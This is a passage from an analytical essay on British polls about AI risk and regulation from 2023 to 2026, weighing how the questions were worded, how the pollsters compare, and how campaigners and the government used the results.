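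YouGov also asked about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. 43% thought it would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Half thought it would be good for businesses, while 57% thought it would be bad for workers. YouGov reported that people over 55 were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to think AGI would make society worse, by 48% to 43%, but a difference of that size between two such groups could easily be due to chance.

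YouGov defined superintelligence as AI more capable than even the smartest humans. In its survey, 42% of respondents expected superintelligence to treat people poorly, 15% expected it to treat them well, and 43% chose neither answer. The same respondents were at least as pessimistic about how people would treat a human-like AI, with 50% expecting people to treat it poorly and 15% expecting them to treat it well.

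These results make majority support for a ban more plausible without confirming it. Fewer people expected AGI to make society worse (43%) than supported the treaty (60%). If opinion had not moved between October and December, at least 17% of the public would have backed a ban without saying that human-level AI would make society worse. Some of them may have worried only about AI well beyond the human level. Others may have wanted a ban as a precaution against harm they didn't expect. And some may have had no firm view until a pollster asked whether they supported a treaty. Asking people to choose between a ban and a specific alternative, such as allowing development under strict licensing, would have helped to separate these groups.

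### The poll of January 2025

Control AI commissioned another YouGov poll fifteen months later. The group's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) covers 2,344 UK adults interviewed on 16 and 17 January, with results weighted to represent the whole adult population. Control AI gave the results first to *Time* magazine, which published them on 6 February, days before world leaders met in Paris for another AI summit. By then the Labour government had repeatedly delayed its promised AI bill. A statement by 16 lawmakers from both major parties accompanied the poll and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

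Some of the results look like a repeat of 2023, but only a few of the questions are close enough to compare.

| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a quick rise to superhuman AI | 74% | 73% | Probably |
| Company liability for harm | 79% | 82% | Probably |
| Trust in technology chief executives | 12% | 9% | Probably, despite the garbled 2023 wording |
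| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% (by treaty) | 60% (by law) | Only roughly |
| Oversight of computing | 74% (registering training runs) | 76% (monitoring large computing clusters) | No |
| Control over releases | 70% (power to prohibit) | 71% (licensing) | No |

None of the comparable figures in the two polls moved by more than three points, which is too little to count as a change. Opinion was about where it had been before Bletchley, even though AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. The polls show no sign of the "growing public anxieties" that Billy Perrigo wrote the results reflected in Time's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*.

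The 2025 poll also asked new questions. Three-quarters supported a ban on AI that can escape the environment in which its developers run it, and 63% supported a ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful. The poll found that 74% wanted the government's AI Safety Institute put into law with the powers of a regulator, and 82% wanted its testing of advanced models to be a legal requirement. Support was highest, at 87%, for a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Broad support for this kind of rule was unsurprising, since the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* records that a nine-country Deltapoll survey had already found broad support for safety testing before Bletchley.

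The proof requirement that 87% supported is less moderate than it sounds. Miotti and Wasil had conceded in 2023 that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", so the requirement, taken literally, could in effect ban the most powerful models until somebody worked out how to prove them safe. Since only 60% supported banning smarter-than-human AI, at least 27% of respondents backed the proof requirement but not the ban. Most of them probably assumed that a competent company could pass the test, as a carmaker can.

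Control AI also reported that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred stronger oversight when they compared the current "unregulated approach" with a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". Asking people to choose between two options should reduce their tendency to agree with whatever is put to them, but if the questions used similar wording, they stated the benefits of supervision and not those of the current approach. A fairer comparison would have mentioned possible drawbacks of supervision, such as slower access to useful products.

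Press criticism of the poll focused on the ban rather than the numbers. BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, an opinion piece on a technology news site, welcomed the demand for proof of safety and shared the public's distrust of technology bosses, but called a ban "a futile endeavor" because other countries would go ahead anyway. This objection is stronger against the 2025 question, about a British law, than the 2023 one, about a treaty that would aim to bind other countries too. Control AI's published results don't show how many people would still want a ban if Britain had to act alone. This matters more now that Control AI is asking members of Parliament to introduce legislation prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI.

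YouGov later collected data on one of these subjects for a different client, Diffusion.Au, which ran a survey of 2,911 UK adults with CPS Insights in December 2025. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* reports that 78% want the AI Security Institute (formerly the Safety Institute) or a similar body to have "real powers to make AI systems safe". This is close to the 74% of January 2025, but the question was worded as if the powers would work, so the four-point difference is not evidence that support has grown.

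## Other polls of the same weeks and the argument over the summit

Four other surveys of British opinion on AI came out within a few weeks of the summit. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023) asked about AI in its regular survey over the summer. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) covers interviews from September. Deltapoll polled for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and Savanta polled for PoliticsHome, a news site that covers Westminster. The table compares their results with YouGov's, using the answers to each pollster's broadest question about AI's effects.

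| Pollster | Interviews in 2023 | Sample | Hopeful answer | Fearful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 26 July to 1 October | 12,511 GB adults (16+) | More benefits than risks, 14% | More risks than benefits, 28% |
| Ipsos | 14 to 20 September | 5,098 UK adults (16+) | More of an opportunity for UK society, 19% | More of a risk, 39% |
| Deltapoll | 9 to 13 October | 1,090 UK adults | – | More risks than benefits (the commonest view) |
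| Savanta | Dates not given; published in summit week | 2,060 people across the UK | Positive impact, 39% | Negative impact, 24% |
| YouGov | Late October | Probably about 2,800 GB adults | Optimistic, 16% | Pessimistic, 35% |

### Extinction, testing and regulation

Ipsos had the soundest sampling method of the commercial pollsters. It recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses and lends tablets to households that are not online, so nobody can sign up out of interest. In its sample, 25% said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, while about 45% of YouGov's respondents claimed at least a fair understanding of it. The two companies offered different answer options (59% of Ipsos's respondents chose "a little"), which may account for much of the gap. But a gap like this would also be expected if volunteer panels attract people who are comfortable with technology.

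Unlike YouGov, Ipsos also asked how likely people thought it was that AI would lead to human extinction. It found that 19% thought this likely, 54% unlikely and 18% neither, while the rest did not know. The 19% is only coincidentally close to YouGov's 18% for people whose first thought about AI is human survival.

Deltapoll asked people in nine countries whether they agreed with a version of the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, so at least 40% of the British respondents agreed. That is about twice the share who told Ipsos that extinction was likely. People can think extinction unlikely and still want to make preventing it a priority, just as they insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Some of the difference will also come from acquiescence, the tendency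 to agree with a statement when asked, especially one that sounds responsible.

In Deltapoll's survey, 76% of British respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe. Support fell to 62% when Deltapoll asked about evaluation by a "government-backed AI safety institute". People's tendency to agree with survey statements should have affected both answers, so the 14-point drop is more informative than either figure. Respondents seem to have liked the idea of testing more than the idea of a government-backed institute doing it, which fits with their low confidence in government. The timing was convenient for ministers, as Deltapoll finished its interviews on 13 October, Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, and the government published the poll the next day under a heading about widespread support for safety testing.

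The best evidence that people wanted more regulation comes from Ipsos, which asked whether the UK government was doing too much, too little or the right amount to regulate AI. In that poll, 60% said too little, 13% the right amount and 3% too much, while 24% did not know. The question did not ask people to agree with a statement, so a tendency to agree would not have skewed the answers. The result supports Control AI's general claim that the public wanted more rules, but it doesn't show which rules.

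### Why Savanta and YouGov disagree

Savanta found that 38% of people trusted the government to develop policies to limit AI's potential risks, while 51% did not. YouGov found that 14% were confident that "current and future UK governments" could regulate AI effectively. The 24-point difference between 38% and 14% is larger than the 2.5 points or so that chance would explain with samples of this size.

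YouGov asked about regulating effectively, which is a harder test for the government than developing policies because the policies have to work. It also asked how much confidence people had, "if any", which makes it easy to say none.

The answer options probably matter as much as the wording. In YouGov's daily question, 13% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, 43% had not very much, 30% had none and 14% did not know. PoliticsHome published only two groups for Savanta's question, those who trusted the government and those who did not, and people with "not very much" confidence could have fallen into either. If 22 of YouGov's 43 points went to trust and 21 to distrust, and 3 points of the don't-knows also went to trust, the totals would be 38% trusting, 51% not trusting and 11% undecided, the same as Savanta's. The same public could therefore have produced both results, though this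 doesn't prove that people would have divided that way.

In January 2025 Survation asked 1,072 British adults whether they trusted Keir Starmer, by then prime minister, to ensure that AI benefited society as a whole. The Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025) reports that 35% did and 55% did not. The result was within four points of Savanta's, even though the pollster, the prime minister and the governing party had all changed. If Savanta's 38% had come from an unusually trusting sample, the two results would probably have differed more. Savanta's inclusion of Northern Ireland hardly matters either, since fewer than 3% of the UK's people live there.

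The gap on AI's effects is harder to explain. Savanta's respondents were more likely to expect a positive impact than a negative one (39% to 24%), but YouGov's were more likely to be pessimistic than optimistic (35% to 16%). Different treatment of people in the middle can't account for this. In YouGov's survey 49% took neither side, compared with 37% in Savanta's. Even if all 12 of those extra points went to the positive side, YouGov's 16% would rise only to 28%. The other 11 points needed to match Savanta's 39% would have to come from people who called themselves pessimistic.

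Some people may dread what AI will do to their own trade while expecting it to make the country richer. Savanta asked about the impact on "UK society and economy", and Ipsos found that people were less negative about AI's effect on the economy (23% saw an opportunity, 32% a risk) than on society (19% and 39%). But more people saw a risk than an opportunity in both cases, so mentioning the economy is unlikely to explain all of Savanta's result.

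In the ONS survey, the balance of opinion reversed between two questions. Twice as many respondents thought AI had more risks than benefits (28%) as thought the opposite (14%). Yet when the same people were asked whether AI would benefit them personally, 32% agreed and 19% disagreed. The questions differed in subject as well as format, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from wording.

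No experiment has isolated why YouGov and Savanta disagree. That would require giving YouGov's questions to a random half of one sample and Savanta's to the other half. Until somebody does this, YouGov's findings on the public mood are safer to rely on, because the ONS, Ipsos and Deltapoll all found more people worried about AI's risks than impressed by its benefits. There is less reason to prefer either pollster's figure on trust. Both found more distrust than trust, and the size of the majority depends on how demanding a standard of trust the question used.

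### Who used which poll

YouGov argued from its figures that the public cared more about everyday life than about extinction, and cited the Trades Union Congress in support. In its release, ControlAI claimed that the poll it had commissioned showed a "broad, demographically and politically diverse mandate" for regulation at home and abroad.

"Mandate" is too strong a word because the poll showed that people approved of proposals YouGov listed for them, and a mandate would also require some sign that they wanted the government to put those proposals first. Savanta came closest to asking about priorities. It found that 46% wanted the government to focus equally on AI's opportunities and risks, 25% wanted more focus on opportunities and 18% wanted more on risks. A minister could fairly reply to Control AI that the public wanted rules but did not want safety to dominate policy.

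On 2 November, the summit's second day, the opposition Labour Party said it would make companies report to a regulator before training models above a certain level of capability. Hayward argued in a *New Statesman* article published that day, *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*, that this suited a cautious country better than Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate. He cited a Survation poll for Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, in which 71% of respondents thought tech companies should "prioritise quality and safety, even if it takes longer", while 12% preferred "rapid innovation, even if it involves taking risks".

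Survation's poll was a fairer test than a list of proposals to support, because both options had a drawback. But it asked how companies should behave, so Sunak could have agreed with the 71% without changing his policy. Hayward gave no dates or sample size. The Control AI poll would have supported him more directly, since 74% backed compulsory registration of large training runs, an idea very similar to Labour's.

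YouGov's survey would have been less helpful to Hayward. Only 13% of Labour voters had confidence in "current and future" governments to regulate AI, when Labour was far ahead in the polls and likely to form the next government. Hayward conceded that the details of Labour's plan "remain obscure" and that the cost of living would matter more to voters.

### Critics and defenders of the summit

Many of the summit's critics objected to the guest list. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, coordinated an open letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, according to its newsletter, *Data Policy Digest*. More than 100 signatories called for communities, civil society and workers to have a voice. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave them some support in a London speech urging attention to the harms AI was already causing.

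The polls support part of this case. Savanta found that 55% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and 8% too little. Opinion on charities and civil society was much more evenly divided, with 26% saying they had too little influence and 19% too much.

In Savanta's poll, 73% said they were concerned about crime and online safety and 70% about jobs. In the ONS survey, 72% said that AI could harm them by using their personal data without consent. Neither published list of harms included human extinction or loss of control over AI, so the results don't show that people ranked these present harms above catastrophic ones. When Savanta asked which subject from the government's AI white paper mattered most for talks with other countries, 31% chose national security, more than any other subject.

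Besides polling, Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI, in which 11 members of the public attended and discussed events at the AI Fringe, a programme of talks held around the summit. At the end of the week they made seven recommendations. The panel was too small to work as a survey, since a random sample of 11 has a margin of error of about 30 points. It was useful because its members heard the arguments before giving a view. However, a campaign for public involvement ran the panel, and different speakers might have led to different recommendations.

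The summit's defenders mostly judged it as diplomacy. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought it had met its narrow aims. He wrote that a fortnight earlier the agreements on testing, the scientific report and future summits would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He did not expect voters to notice. Savanta found that 76% thought it important for the UK to host the summit, but this doesn't show he was wrong, because people who hadn't heard of the summit would have learned of it from the question. The same caution applies to the 73% who thought it important for China to attend. Even Brazil, the lowest of the seven countries Savanta asked about, got 63%, so much of the figure reflects a general feeling that big countries should be there.

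Gill also credited Sunak with a fairly optimistic public narrative, citing prime-time news coverage of driverless cars and possible cancer cures. YouGov had described the same week's front pages as apocalyptic. Television and newspapers may have differed in tone, or the tone may have changed once the summit began, but neither Gill nor YouGov counted the coverage.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit at greater length in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He agreed with critics that great powers and rich companies had dominated, that the declaration was thin on detail, and that established firms might use regulation to keep out competitors. But he argued that the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting at all, and that governments had suffered badly from never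 holding such a conversation about the internet.

Martin's sharpest point was that he feared talk of extinction would distract AI policymakers from present harms, as had happened in cyber security. Years earlier, he wrote, governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and neglected the flawed software behind everyday theft and disruption. Martin supported the summit but shared this concern with its critics. Whether the concern is justified depends on whether the extreme risk is real, which public polls can't settle. Martin also reported a worry that alarming coverage could turn people against useful technology. YouGov's figures for first thoughts had barely moved since May, so the polls gave little sign of that before the summit.

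None of these four articles cites YouGov's own survey. Gill and Martin cite no polls, and Hayward and PoliticsHome cite only other polls. Four articles are far too few to show that nobody used YouGov's figures. Showing that would take a proper search of newspapers, think-tank reports and Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The Control AI poll, by contrast, had reached supporters of Campaign for AI Safety before the summit opened.

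### Public opinion and the law since Bletchley

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most powerful AI. By early December 2025 it had not proposed a bill, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. But a day later the Ada Lovelace Institute released a poll indicating that the public wanted independent AI regulation, as Hersey (2025) reported in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*.

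The institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, had surveyed 1,928 UK adults. Parker (2025) reports the results for it in *Great (public) expectations*. Of the respondents, 89% thought it important that AI be independently regulated, 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Parker calls this a "severe misalignment" between the public and the government.

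Respondents may have agreed with much of the poll because people tend to agree with survey statements, and it is hard to imagine many saying that independent regulation is unimportant. Only 38% thought that keeping pace with other countries mattered "even if this means lighter rules", a more informative result because agreeing meant accepting a trade-off.

Parker also wrote that the public had "never wanted regulation more". The best support for this is a question that the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked in two surveys. In its *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in a survey from before ChatGPT's release. The ten-point rise is too large to be due to chance, but two surveys can't show that demand for regulation had never been higher. YouGov's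 September 2026 article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that public unease has continued to grow.

The law has changed much less. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, a report by a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to see new models before release. The state has no statutory right of access, and no power to make companies report incidents or to halt a dangerous model. These were the main gaps in the arrangements that governments made at Bletchley three years earlier.

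Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought this was overstated, because copyright owners can sue a developer but the law does not forbid training itself. The argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

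Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, takes the danger more seriously. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, which is close to what 76% of Deltapoll's British respondents supported in 2023. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute that had briefed him. But he wants international agreement before a British law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for an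 AI bill.

The nearest thing to one is a clause in a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers added the clause in October and that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it, it could close part of the gap Parker described. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

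On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that Britain might lose access to technology from the United States and China if it acted alone. The gap between the public and the government on compulsory testing therefore remains. However, the poll questions about testing, as reported, did not mention the risk Reynolds raised. The closest question, in the Ada Lovelace poll, was whether the government should prioritise British AI companies even if that meant going without more powerful foreign products. Fewer than a quarter disagreed, but supporting British firms is a more appealing reason to give up a good product than a testing rule would be.
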